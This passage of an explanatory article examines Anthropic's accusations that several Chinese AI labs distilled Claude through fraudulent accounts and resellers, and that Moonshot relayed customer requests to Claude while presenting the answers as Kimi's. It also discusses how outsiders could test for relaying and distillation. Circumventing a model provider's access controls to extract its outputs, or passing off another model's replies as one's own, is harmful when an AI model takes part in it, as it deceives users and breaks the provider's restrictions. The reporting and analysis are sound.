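| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

DeepSeek's new count is about 80 times the February one. If it is accurate, Lambert's reason for dismissing DeepSeek's use of Claude no longer holds.

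The totals are a poor measure of how much each company's models learned from Claude. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, allegedly rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning. But Anthropic says Zhipu used most of the exchanges counted over one ten-day period to clean up material already collected. Zhipu also allegedly used Claude to grade answers and filter training data. A model trained on text that Claude only selected might not pick up much of Claude's style, so tests for that style could miss Claude's influence.

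Identifying the company behind an account can be difficult too. Anthropic found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because different companies use the same resellers. An account's internet address is therefore weak evidence by itself. Anthropic says it made its attributions with high confidence, but its report doesn't include the records outsiders would need to check them.

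### Was Kimi answering?

Anthropic also accused Moonshot of acting as a relay. It says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days to forward almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, then showed customers the replies as if they came from Kimi. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models. Anthropic says DeepSeek forwarded requests from selected users who reached its models through other companies' coding tools.

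Outsiders can test for a relay more easily than for distillation, at least while the relay is running. When a developer publishes its model's weights, a tester can run the model and compare its answers with those from the developer's service and from Claude. But if the service forwards only some requests, the tester has to send the kind it forwards. An ordinary chat with DeepSeek might not show whether requests from coding tools were forwarded.

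Relaying can also confuse a test for distillation. In July 2026 the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to make Kimi K3, citing information held by the US government. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that users circulated a screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

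K3 calling itself Claude is weak evidence of distillation, because models often get their own names wrong. K3 could have learned the name from Claude's answers or from web pages. If someone questioned K3 through Moonshot's service, the service might have relayed the question to Claude. Running K3's published weights on an independent computer would rule out a relay. To separate the other two explanations, a tester would need to know how often comparable models that had not learned from Claude make the same mistake.

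### Replies from the accused and from sceptics

Chinese officials rejected the claim about K3 and said the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some cited K3's technical innovations.

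When Bloomberg asked about the September charges, Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside office hours, as 林 reports. Shortly before, China's commerce ministry had said that similar claims from US security agencies had no factual or legal basis, and had threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. This general denial came too early to address the details in Anthropic's report.

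Anthropic has its own interests in the dispute. It competes with the companies it accuses, and in February it argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips, a policy it already supported. OpenAI has made a similar complaint. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. This somewhat supports Anthropic's account, although OpenAI is a competitor too.

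No one has yet independently confirmed the September claims about account networks and relayed requests. An outside auditor could compare Anthropic's account records with Moonshot's server logs for the ten days in question. Matching times and message lengths would be strong evidence that Moonshot had forwarded the requests, whatever Kimi's answers looked like.
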